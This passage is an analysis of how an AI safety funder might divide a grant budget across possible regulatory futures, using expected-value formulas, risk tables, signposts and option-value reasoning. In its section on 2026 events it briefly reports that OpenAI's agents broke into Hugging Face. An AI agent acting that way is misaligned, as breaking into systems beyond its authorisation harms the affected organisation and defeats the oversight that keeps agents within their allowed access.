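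A device built for a treaty might not help much if it arrives after the signing. Astral Codex Ten notes that the START nuclear treaties between the United States and Russia held for a few decades, but the Iran nuclear deal barely lasted two years. If a treaty were as short as the Iran deal, a device that arrived two years after the signing would arrive as the treaty ended.

If design and testing take two of the three years and cost little, a foundation can shorten the wait by funding them now and leaving manufacturing, which takes the third year, to governments.

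Kokotajlo argues that a treaty would not need new devices. Inspectors could start today by visiting data centers and checking that the chips are unplugged and cold. This would be extremely expensive, because the chips would earn nothing until monitored centers were ready. On this view, the devices are valuable mainly because they would make a treaty much cheaper to start, which matters because a president might refuse to sign one that shut down the AI industry for a year.

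If a bet does good only under a treaty, and a treaty has probability p, the bet must do at least 1/p times as much good there, per dollar, as a robust investment does on average. At the 5 to 20% probability that Plan A gives its own plan, that means 5 to 20 times as much. This is plausible for the first $500,000 spent on a neglected field, but not for the fifth of the budget that the 80/20 split gave to inspection hardware.

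Treaty verification seems neglected. Cankaya writes that a single person with the right skills can make a difference. Cankaya is recruiting for the field and has reason to stress the shortage, but only about 40 people attended the workshop, which Cankaya calls the first of its kind.

### Uses outside the intended regime

Some investments that seem useful under only one regime would also be useful under others. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the location of compute, and how much of it goes to training, among the things that governments can check now or in the near future. Export officials want to know both. A private audit could also help enforce the November export rule, because a data center could show that a customer qualified for an exemption without having to read the customer's data.

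A licensing authority could use the same tools. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* notes that tapped traffic could prove that evaluators had tested the claimed model and not a decoy. Companies might want some of the equipment for security. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes data centers that run models and use one-way links and strict internal divisions to resist theft. RAND says developers can build them with proven technology. Aarne's *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* (2025) argues that operators should be able to prove to outside auditors how a data center is set up and what it is running.

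A bet's other uses can change its score considerably. If they raised the payoffs of inspection hardware in the fictional example to 2 under light regulation and 4 under licensing, its expected value would rise from 1.6 to 3.4, still well below that of security.

Grantees have an incentive to exaggerate these uses, so the board should test each claim the same way. A grantee who cites export control, for example, should be able to name an official who wants the device. A customer's needs may also differ from a treaty's requirements. A bank might accept proof that relies on Nvidia's chips, but the Chinese government wouldn't. If a customer will pay for the simpler version, the foundation should pay for the extra work needed to make it acceptable to a rival government.

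## Allowing for investments that change which regime arrives

An inspection device that made a treaty cheaper to start could also make the treaty more likely. The payoff tables so far omit this effect because they keep the probability of each future the same whatever the board funds.

That assumption suited the Colorado River planners, since a new pipeline doesn't affect rainfall. It is much less safe for AI, where safety work can influence which regime arrives because researchers also brief legislators and people cite companies' test results in speeches.

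### Adding the change in probability

To correct the tables, the board needs to know how dangerous each future is to begin with. Let r(j) be the risk of catastrophe in future j without the investment, u(i, j) the number of percentage points by which investment i lowers that risk, and Δp(i, j) the amount by which the investment changes the future's probability. The total reduction in risk is then:

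Σⱼ p(j) × u(i, j) − Σⱼ Δp(i, j) × [r(j) − u(i, j)]

The first sum is the old expected value, and the second is what the tables leave out. The changes in probability must add up to zero, because making one future more likely makes others less likely. If an investment changes none of the probabilities, the second sum is zero.

Greenblatt's estimates of takeover risk, 75% under Plan E and 7% under Plan A, show how large the second sum can be. An investment that moved one percentage point of probability from E to A would lower total risk by 0.01 × (75 − 7), or 0.68 percentage points. He gave a 45% chance to Plan D, in which a small team works inside a company that barely cares about the risk. Research that cut the risk within Plan D by one percentage point would lower total risk by 0.45 points.

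Changing the regime appears to be the better investment, but no grant is likely to turn a world with almost no safety effort into one with a treaty. Smaller shifts between regimes would reduce risk by less. Greenblatt put the risk under Plan D at 45%, and in 2026 he raised his estimate for Plan A to about 19% unless governments carry it out almost ideally.

| Change | Points of total risk removed if Plan A's risk is 7% | If it is 19% |
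|---|---|---|
| Move one point of probability from E to A | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| Move one point of probability from D to A | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Move one point of probability from E to D | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Cut the risk within D by one point | 0.45 | 0.45 |

With the newer estimate, getting a careless company to support even a small safety team is worth slightly more, per point of probability, than turning Plan D into a treaty.

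Even these figures may overstate the value of political work. A world that adopts Plan A without lobbying probably has unusually capable leaders, which is partly why its risk is low. A treaty that passes narrowly after years of lobbying might have weaker rules and more reluctant members, so a funder who helped pass it would reduce risk by less than the table indicates.

### MIRI's case for a halt

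Barnett and Scher think every trajectory except a coordinated halt carries an unacceptable risk of catastrophe. If they are right, an investment's effect on which trajectory occurs matters far more than its effect on the risk within one. Suppose the risk is 90% without a halt and 10% with one (invented figures). Moving one point of probability toward a halt would lower total risk by 0.8 points. A research program that removed half a point of risk from a trajectory with a 45% chance of occurring would lower total risk by about 0.2 points.

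One objection is that no major government wants a halt. MIRI responds that governments should begin with an "off switch", meaning the laws, institutions and monitoring they would need to stop dangerous AI projects and check that others had stopped. They could build it without committing to use it. It would also help against terrorism, so people who doubt that AI could cause extinction might still support it. After a frightening incident, governments could use the switch for a short pause while they negotiated a longer moratorium. Medical research with narrow AI systems could probably continue.

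It makes sense to fund this work early, because a government that decided to stop AI development after a disaster might otherwise need years to build the means to do it. But one powerful country could misuse the same tools to shut down every project except its own.

Barnett and Scher also doubt that light regulation can last, because governments will want more control as AI becomes important to their armies and economies. Grants that only alarm politicians could therefore do harm. A senator who learns that AI may soon give one country a decisive advantage could support a treaty, but could just as easily support a national project to gain it first. A grantee who promises to raise awareness should explain what they will ask officials to do.

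The AI Futures Project is sympathetic to a full shutdown of AI development but doesn't recommend one, because it expects such an agreement to be unstable and hard to win support for. MIRI's Nate Soares doubts that the project's own Plan A would work as written. But he says attempting it might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to shut AI development down, in a comment collected in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. Someone who shares Soares's view could fund Plan A for what governments might learn from trying it.

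### Whether political will is the bottleneck

Some advocates think the field already has more good ideas than governments or companies are willing to use. SaferAI, which rates companies' safety practices, gave the top company 35%. A company that adopted every best practice its competitors already use would score 59%, which is still far from full marks but would require no new research.

There are also few advocates. Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, estimated in 2025 that American AI governance had about 203 full-time researchers and 56 advocates. He had an interest in the answer, but even if he missed half the advocates, researchers would outnumber them by nearly two to one. A report alone was clearly not enough to get senators to act in 2024, when a bipartisan Senate working group recommended spending at least $32 billion over three years on AI development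 and safeguards and little followed, according to ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026).

The case against this view is that a foundation can rarely change what a government does. In trials with voters, the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman found that even long, personal doorstep conversations changed attitudes only slightly, and that most ordinary campaign contact before American general elections had almost no effect. Meetings with officials may work better, because a persuaded official can write a rule, but hardly anyone has measured this. AI companies can also pay for many more meetings than a foundation can.

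Suppose a research grant would cut the risk within Plan D by 0.1 percentage points, which lowers total risk by 0.045 points. Using Greenblatt's original figures, a political grant of the same size would have to move about 0.12 points of probability from Plan D to Plan A to match it. In other words, it would need about a 1 in 850 chance of bringing about Plan A instead of Plan D. With his newer estimate for Plan A, the chance would have to be about 1 in 580.

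Odds like these don't seem absurd for a large foundation with good contacts in Washington and Beijing, but they are much harder to believe for a small grant to a group no official has heard of. If officials are already becoming more worried because AI is improving, the grant might also bring their decision forward by only a few weeks.

Greenblatt would put most effort into Plans C and D. But in his reaction to the AI Futures Project's scenario, he also calls Plan A worth pushing for, though unlikely. He expects a partial version to go quite far if it includes verification and strong transparency. A political grant could therefore still deliver part of its benefit if the treaty it aims for never happens.

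### Weak rules and strong rules

Most political grants will lead to weak rules if they lead to any. People who want much stricter regulation disagree about whether weak rules are progress.

A weak rule can help in four ways. Mandatory testing might catch a dangerous model directly, although the chance is small. Monitoring developers and chips gives later regulators information they will need. Rules that require companies to publish test results, or protect employees who report wrongdoing, make it more likely that alarming behavior becomes public while there is still time to respond. Finally, politicians who have regulated AI once may find it easier to do so again.

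Time spent on a weak bill might have gone to a strong one, and once the weak bill passes, legislators can say they have dealt with the problem. Weak rules also slow useful technology somewhat, and company leaders argue that clumsy rules interfere with better internal practices. Supporting a weak bill doesn't always take much time, though. When California considered SB 53, a group could endorse it in an afternoon without taking support from a stronger bill.

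Psychologists have studied a related effect in individuals, called the foot in the door, in which people who agree to a small request become more willing to agree to a large one. A 1983 meta-analysis by Arthur Beaman and colleagues found weak and inconsistent effects, some in the opposite direction. Legislatures are different enough from individuals that these findings are weak evidence either way about how legislatures behave. Historical cases are also hard to interpret, because growing public concern can produce a weak law and then a strong one without the first causing the second.

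The danger that a weak law will block stronger ones is easier to check, because it is in the text of the bill. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) describes a House bill from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan that would require large developers to publish safety frameworks but would also override state laws on AI development for three years. Those could be all the years when a strong state law would matter most. Senator Maria Cantwell opposes such an override if the federal standard is too weak. A funder can reasonably support weak rules that leave room for stronger ones, but should be much more careful about rules that forbid them.

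### What the events of 2026 show

At first, the year looks like a natural test of whether disclosure changes policy. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and more incidents became public over the following weeks. ABC News reports that in early September Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation into OpenAI over the break-in. On the weekend of September 12, the heads of several AI companies called for more regulation. Senators were negotiating a bill, and by the end of the month the companies had signed the White House accord.

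Disclosure can give officials a subject to investigate and an argument to use. Hawley's investigation is the best evidence that disclosure had an effect, because it was about a particular incident and could hardly have begun without news of it. Senator Andy Kim cited recent disclosures when he spoke in support of Mark Warner's safety bill on September 29, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

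The evidence that the incidents led to the Senate draft is much weaker. John Thune and Amy Klobuchar were building on a similar bill that they had moved through committee in the previous Congress, well before any of the incidents. The break-in may have made the bill more urgent, but Republican senators said they had not discussed AI regulation in depth at their September 15 policy lunch.

Besides the incidents, the companies' leaders also made their appeal, models improved, and an election was approaching. Nobody can observe what would have happened if OpenAI had kept quiet, so the order of events isn't enough to separate these causes. Gold and Wu (2026), in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, found that the executives' apparent agreement was also shallow. OpenAI was the most supportive of the Senate talks, while Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups worried that the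 talks would let the industry police itself.

The failure to pass a law also doesn't prove that disclosure is useless. Without the incidents, there might not have been an accord either. Warner's explanation was that Congress waits for a shock: "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment." Congress acted fast in the 2008 financial crisis and the COVID-19 pandemic, but both immediately harmed millions of people, while most voters never noticed the break-in at Hugging Face.

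Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, argues that an incident changes someone's mind only if it fits what they already consider a sign of danger, is quick to recognize, and points to an obvious next step. The summer's incidents did not point clearly to a next step, because lawmakers had several competing bills and no agreement on what to do first. A funder who expects a larger shock could pay now for lawyers to help supporters of these bills agree on a shared text. American private foundations have to be careful, because they pay a penalty tax on grants earmarked for lobbying.

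### When safety work reassures the wrong people

The same evidence of danger can also help opponents of regulation if it comes with evidence that someone is dealing with the problem. After the White House meeting, House Speaker Mike Johnson did not commit to legislation and, according to Roll Call, praised an industry statement that promised "robust internal controls and layers of internal and external review". People trained by a safety foundation are likely to do some of that external review.

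Reassurance probably didn't change Johnson's mind, though. Two weeks earlier, before there was any accord, he had already said the companies could police themselves. The promise of outside review gave him a better argument for that position. The promise could matter more for undecided members, who may accept that argument, but nobody seems to have measured how many do.

Voluntary work can instead make legislation more likely. Hawley said he was glad the administration was already testing some models informally, and he cited this as a reason to give the tests a firmer basis in law. Senator Thom Tillis wanted the industry to work out its own rules first, and Congress could then codify some of them. The accord leaves room for this, but whether anyone follows through depends on the new Congress.

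Safety work can also speed up deployment. A grant that made the cybersecurity safeguards for OpenAI's Astra model cheaper would have made its release safer, but might also have brought it forward. Jensen Huang of Nvidia said at the White House that "safety is how trust is earned" (quoted in Basu). If customers and officials trust AI more, companies can sell more of it and train the next model sooner.

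Withholding good safety work to make AI look frightening would still be a mistake. People would suffer harm that the work could have prevented, and officials who discovered the tactic would have little reason to believe the next warning. The better remedy is to make narrow findings hard to present as general guarantees.

### Independent incident investigations

Suppose the board is considering a group that would investigate AI incidents, as METR and Greenblatt did at OpenAI. The board estimates that the group's lessons would cut the risk within Plan D by 0.2 points, which lowers total risk by 0.09 points. If the group's reports also moved 0.1 points of probability from D to A, the benefit would rise to about 0.13 points. But if the reports reassured officials and moved probability from A to D, a shift of only 0.24 points would cancel the original 0.09-point benefit.

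The board can't detect a shift that small by watching Congress, but it could test the mechanism on state legislators. The United States has about 7,400 of them, and many will vote on AI bills. Researchers could randomly divide them into three groups. One would receive a neutral briefing on AI, another an accurate account of an incident, and the third the same account plus a description of the company's fixes and the outside investigation. The researchers would then record who sponsored or voted for binding safety rules in the next session.

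If 10% of the neutral group did so, the researchers would need roughly 1,800 legislators in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 13%. There are enough legislators for this, although some might discuss the briefings with one another, which would make differences between the groups harder to detect, and many might never read them. If the second group became more supportive and the third did not, the board would have good evidence that accounts of fixes and reviews cancel the political effect of disclosure. If the third group was at least as supportive as the second, the board could worry less about that effect being cancelled.

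Such a trial would reveal little about presidents or treaty negotiators. To study them, researchers would have to interview officials soon after a decision, ask what changed their minds, and check the answers against drafts and emails from before the incident.

Until someone does this work, the board should score the investigators mainly on what other developers learn from them and enter zero for their effect on which regime arrives. A grantee that wants more credit should name the officials it expects to influence and the decision those officials face. The grant agreement should also require each report to state on its first page what the investigators did not examine. Otherwise, a legislator who reads only that an independent investigation took place could easily assume it covered the company's fixes, which METR's investigation at OpenAI did not.

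## Dividing a budget and revising it as the regime becomes clear

Once the board has scored its options, it can sort them by asking two questions about each grant. Would the grant be useful in every future on the list? If not, could the grantee still start in time once the regime the grant depends on looked likely?

The core of the budget goes to grants that are useful under all three regimes, and the board funds these now. A bet on one regime needs money now only if preparing it takes longer than the warning the board can expect, which is true of training license reviewers. The board keeps a reserve for work that can wait, such as writing application forms.

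### An example budget of 100 units

Suppose the foundation has $30 million for three years, so one unit is $300,000.

| Group | Grant | Units |
|---|---|---|
| Core | Evaluation methods, independent testers and contracts for access | 20 |
| Core | Attempts to steal models, agent containment and data center designs that allow inspection | 18 |
| Core | Incident definitions, emergency contacts and crisis exercises | 14 |
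| Core | Independent measurement of interpretability tools' error rates | 9 |
| Core | Public chip estimates, tests of location checks and a common record format | 7 |
| Long-lead bets | People who can review a license application | 7 |
| Long-lead bets | Treaty verification | 6 |
| Long-lead bets | Long-term interpretability | 1 |
| Reserve | Uncommitted | 18 |

These shares are judgments, and another board could reasonably change most of them by several units. Security is the most robust practice, but it gets less than evaluations because AI companies can pay for their own protection. They can pay for testing too, but a regulator would have less reason to trust testers who depend on the companies' money. Incident work gets 14 units mainly because exercises need many people's time. Interpretability gets less because companies already fund it. Compute tracking also gets less, because public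 estimates are cheap and governments can pay for the registers.

Seven units would pay three license reviewers about $230,000 a year each for three years. Six would pay for three verification demonstrations at $500,000 each and leave $300,000 for drafting procedures. If the chance of a treaty is 10%, this work must do ten times as much good under a treaty as the core does on average to be equally worth funding, so the board funds only a few demonstrations. The single unit for long-term interpretability is a tenth of the board's interpretability spending.

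### Option value and the cost of waiting

Option value is the value of being able to act later, when more is known. To use it, a planner pays now for the part of a project that takes time but costs little, decides what news would justify the rest, and later finishes or drops the project accordingly. New York's George Washington Bridge opened in 1931 with one deck, but its engineers had made it strong enough to carry a second. The owners added the lower deck in 1962 without having to build another bridge.

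Suppose an inspection device costs two units to design and eight to build. It would do as much good as 60 units spent on the core if there is a treaty, and no good otherwise. With a 10% chance of a treaty, paying for everything now has a net expected value of 0.1 × 60 − 10 = −4. If the board pays for the design, then learns for certain whether a treaty is coming and builds the device only if it is, the net expected value is 0.1 × (60 − 8) − 2 = 3.2.

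Real news is less reliable. Suppose the sign the board is waiting for would appear 60% of the time when a treaty is coming and 20% of the time when it isn't. The board would then build the device in 6% + 18% = 24% of cases, and a treaty would follow in only a quarter of those. The expected value of designing first falls to 0.06 × 60 − 0.24 × 8 − 2 = −0.32, so the design is not quite worth funding. If the design cost one unit, the value would be 0.68. Designing now and building later therefore makes sense only if the design is very cheap or the sign is fairly reliable.

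Holding money back also has a drawback. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety, argues in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that organizations need time to hire and plan, so money today is worth more to them than money in two years. If money spent next year did 20% less good than the same amount spent now, the board would gain by waiting only if the news led it to a grant more than 25% better. This is a good reason to keep the reserve well below half the budget.

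Part of a reserve can do some good before it is spent if it is offered as a prize. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), whose main donor is the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, has announced a prize of $5 million to $20 million for starting independently supervised inspections between frontier AI companies, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). The prize gives companies a reason to start inspections, and the sponsors keep their money if none of them does.

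### Dynamic adaptive planning

The board also has to decide what would release the reserve, preferably before anyone has a favorite grant in mind. Dynamic adaptive planning is a method for writing such decisions into a plan. Walker, Marchau and Kwakkel (2019), in *Dynamic Adaptive Planning*, give it five steps:

1. Set the goals, the limits and the available options.
2. Choose a first plan and list the conditions it needs to succeed.
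3. Find what could break those conditions, or improve on them, and act now where that is worthwhile.
4. Choose signposts to watch and the level of each that will trigger a change.
5. Prepare the changes in advance.

They illustrate the steps with a simplified example about Amsterdam's Schiphol airport, which they say is not a realistic plan. The airport wants to keep its market share without exposing more people to noise. The first plan is to use the existing runways better, insulate nearby homes, and design new capacity without building it. One danger is that climate change could make southwesterly winds more common. Those winds cut hourly capacity almost in half, so Schiphol would then need a sixth runway. The planners get the designs ready but start construction only if the winds get worse. Another danger is that KLM, which operates more than half of the scheduled flights, might move many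 of them to Paris, so the airport courts other airlines and plans how it would adapt the terminal.

The triggers include numbers, but these are only illustrative. If demand grows 25% more slowly than expected, the airport delays or cancels investments. If demand collapses or surges, the planners reconsider the whole plan.

Four North Carolina cities, including Raleigh and Durham, have used a related approach to manage their water supplies. Lempert describes a study that helped them replace fixed operating rules with triggers based on the risk of a shortage, and link those triggers to long-term investment plans they can revise.

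A plan like this works only if people follow it. The climate strategy that Robalino and Lempert studied would end the technology subsidy once market data showed that the technology had succeeded or failed, but they did not examine how to make a future legislature comply. A foundation has the same problem on a smaller scale. Its board can write the triggers into its minutes and require a vote, with written reasons, before ignoring one.

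### Signposts for 2027

| Signpost | What it would show | What it would not show |
|---|---|---|
| Accord standards and board reviews, due by January 31 | Whether six companies keep voluntary promises on time | Any move toward licensing |
| Formal EU investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly this month | The Commission is willing to use its powers on leading American companies | Those powers cover tests inside a lab |
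| Chip tracking in the US defense bill, possibly this winter | Washington will follow exported chips | The United States will register chips at home |
| A committee vote in the new Congress on a power to refuse releases | Licensing has sponsors who can move a bill | The bill has 60 Senate votes or the president's support |
| Agreement on Britain's Manchester Compact during its 2027 G20 presidency | Major powers can agree on common language, perhaps including disclosure | The United States or China would accept inspectors or a limit on capability |

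Before the January deadline, the board should write down how it would interpret each possible result, because the results are easy to misread. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, may let the industry set up its own body for safety and security standards. Good standards in January could strengthen the case for self-regulation, while missed deadlines could help supporters of a binding law.

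The board could also mistake a new federal law for a move toward licensing. In June, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covered a House draft that would be the most important American AI law so far, but a safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. If it passed, light regulation would become more likely to last. A bill that lets an official block a model's release would be a better sign of licensing.

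In Europe, a decision on whether the AI Act's research exemption covers internal testing would be more informative than a new investigation. If the Commission won that argument, the board could spend three units from the reserve helping testers present their results as evidence for European officials.

The board could release six units for more license reviewers when a congressional committee approves a bill granting the power to refuse licenses, and another six if either chamber passes it. Together, these payments would use two-thirds of the reserve, so the second should depend on how likely the bill is to become law. An agreement between the United States and China to let their engineers test an inspection device together would be a better sign of a treaty than any event now scheduled, none of which would be strong evidence.

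### Updating the chance of a treaty

Suppose the two governments announce such a test, and the board thinks the announcement is three times as likely if a treaty is coming as if it isn't. It started with a 10% chance of a treaty, which is odds of 1 to 9. The update multiplies the odds by three:

new odds = 3 × (0.10 / 0.90) = 1/3

new chance = (1/3) / (1 + 1/3) = 25%

This is a big change, but the chance of a treaty is still far below the 54% at which inspection hardware overtook security in the earlier example. To reach that point, the announcement would have to be 10.5 times as likely before a treaty as otherwise. Even two independent signs of the first kind would raise the chance only to 50%, and two news stories about the same summit are not independent.

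The core should therefore stay as it is. The board might draw on the reserve, because at a 25% chance of a treaty, the verification work has to do only four times as much good under a treaty as the core does on average, instead of ten. The board could release six units and double its spending on verification.

If no announcement came by the end of 2027, the chance of a treaty would fall to about 5%, assuming the 60% and 20% chances used above were for an announcement by that date. The verification grantees should then finish their current demonstrations, but the board probably shouldn't pay for new ones.

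### Companies, governments and careers

These shares suit a philanthropic funder, which can support unpopular work but can't compel anyone to use it. Other investors can sort their options the same way but may choose different shares.

| Investor | Core | Long-lead bets | Reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philanthropic funder | 68 | 14 | 18 |
| AI company | 85 | 10 | 5 |
| Government agency | 65 | 30 | 5 |
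| Researcher | Skills that transfer | One specialty | Savings and contacts |

An AI company should spend most of its core budget on protecting weights, containing agents and monitoring its own models, because it has access to these systems and is immediately responsible for them. It needs little cash in reserve if it can move people between projects. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists separate teams already at Google DeepMind, including ones for interpretability, risk assessment, mitigations and loss of control. A sensible bet would be to write a complete safety case for one model now, as if the company were applying for a license.

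A government agency can make larger bets on specific regimes, because it would run the licensing office or send the treaty inspectors. It can also spend more of its core budget on chip registers and incident-reporting channels, since it can require companies to report. Its unspent money may expire at the end of the year, so its reserve should be mostly trained staff and contracts it can expand.

A government agency that tests AI models may not last. Founders Pledge, a philanthropic funder, warns that evaluation capacity is "worthless if the institutions that use it get dismantled", and writes that political support for Britain's AI safety infrastructure has weakened. It gave $63,000 to a coalition whose data standard makes evaluation results comparable across models and laboratories. CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, has adopted the standard, which would still be useful to other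 testers if CAISI closed.

A researcher can't divide a career into 100 units, but can reasonably specialize in something as uncertain as treaty verification if the skills have other uses, because the field as a whole can diversify. Someone who learns to secure data center hardware, for example, could work for a company if there were no treaty. Savings matter because changing specialty may mean months without pay. BlueDot Impact, a training organization, offers up to $200,000 to people moving into full-time AI safety or biosecurity work, and Manifund reports an average decision time of 12 days.

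Researchers could also become grantmakers. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* says that dozens of philanthropists hope to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety and governance within several years, but very few people can find and vet projects to fund. It is a recruitment post for Coefficient Giving, which has a reason to stress the shortage. Still, grantmaking skills would be useful under any regime, as long as the money arrives.

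### How funders divide the money now

Published figures show who gives money much better than they show what it pays for. Manifund's estimates, in millions of dollars, are:

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | 100 |
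| SFF | 35 | 64 |
| Seven smaller funders | About 32 | About 138 |

On these figures, Coefficient Giving's share would fall from about 72% to 54% even as its giving more than doubles. Manifund warns that it may count some money twice, because funders give to each other, and that some totals include work outside AI safety. Coefficient Giving itself counts $168 million for technical safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects over $1 billion this year.

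Funding is more concentrated than it appears in the table. Dustin Moskovitz, one of Coefficient Giving's two main donors, is also paying for $29 million of the $63 million that SFF recommended in its main 2026 round. The next-largest funder, the OpenAI Foundation, owns a large stake in OpenAI, so a group that tests OpenAI's models may not want the foundation's money.

*A genealogy of AI safety* has the fullest breakdown of funding by type of work, listing 79 grants worth $764 million between 2005 and mid-2026. About $326 million (43%) went to field-building, $97 million (13%) to evaluations, and $1 million to interpretability. The field-building total includes Britain's government AI taskforce, even though it tested models, and some entries are announced budgets rather than payments. The interpretability figure leaves out companies' own teams and $50 million that investors put into the startup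 Goodfire, so a funder who relied on it would think interpretability far more neglected than it is. The list also has no separate totals for incident reporting or compute tracking, because it sorts grants by broader fields.

No published data break down safety spending by the regime in which the work would be useful. A few large funders could fill this gap by adding one question to their grant forms: "Under which rules would nobody use this work?"

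### How the procedure fails

False precision is the easiest failure to detect. To check for it, each board member can divide the 100 units alone before the board discusses the budget. If their figures for security range from 10 to 30, the difference between 18 and 20 is meaningless, and the members should discuss why they disagree. Experienced funders can also miss their plans by a lot. SFF expected to give $2 million to $4 million through its 2026 "Freedom" track but recommended $31 million.

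If every funder follows the same procedure, they may all choose the same safe grants. Strong evaluation groups would be offered more money than they could use, weak ones would get funded too, and only a few dozen people would still be working on verification. To avoid this, a funder should compare its plan with what others are already paying for. A small foundation might reasonably put half its money into a neglected bet if Coefficient Giving was already funding the core. Coefficient Giving diversifies internally, with most of its AI teams organized by theme and another planning for transformative AI within a few years. However, a single mistake by its leaders could still affect every team.

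Relying on a few donors is dangerous even when they choose their grants well. The FTX Future Fund pledged about $160 million at its launch in 2022, but *A genealogy of AI safety* can trace only $18.7 million in AI safety grants before FTX collapsed that November. Some grantees had to return money. A board should ask what its grantees would do if they lost their largest donor.

A signpost can also appear too late. *Designing a monitoring system to detect signals to adapt to uncertain climate* (2018) treats finding signals that are both timely and reliable as an open problem, even in water planning. The earliest signs are usually the least reliable. If a device takes three years to develop, the signing of a treaty comes too late to trigger the work, so the board has to act on an earlier sign and accept more false alarms.

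The funder's own delays use up part of the warning time. SFF's main 2026 round closed on April 22, and its recommendations came out more than five months later, on September 30. By contrast, Coefficient Giving approved a $10 million grant 12 days after the first conversation. SFF also has a faster system, in which about 40 people can each approve grants from a budget of roughly $400,000 to $500,000. The foundation could test its reserve by simulating a trigger and timing how long a grantee would wait for the money.

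Finally, a board may call work "robust" when it means that nobody objects to it. A conference on responsible AI would be welcome under light regulation, licensing or a treaty, but it might not reduce risk under any of them. Publishing how often outsiders managed to steal a company's models would be useful in nearly every future, but the company might hate it. If no grant in the portfolio has ever annoyed a company or an official, the board may be making this mistake. For each core grant, the board should be able to name a decision that the work could change and the person who would make it.

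Some objections are justified. SFF now asks a panel of outside organizations for opinions on grants with disputed effects, but the panel can't veto a grant. A foundation could copy this arrangement so that one critic can't block a useful grant, but the board still hears why it might do harm.
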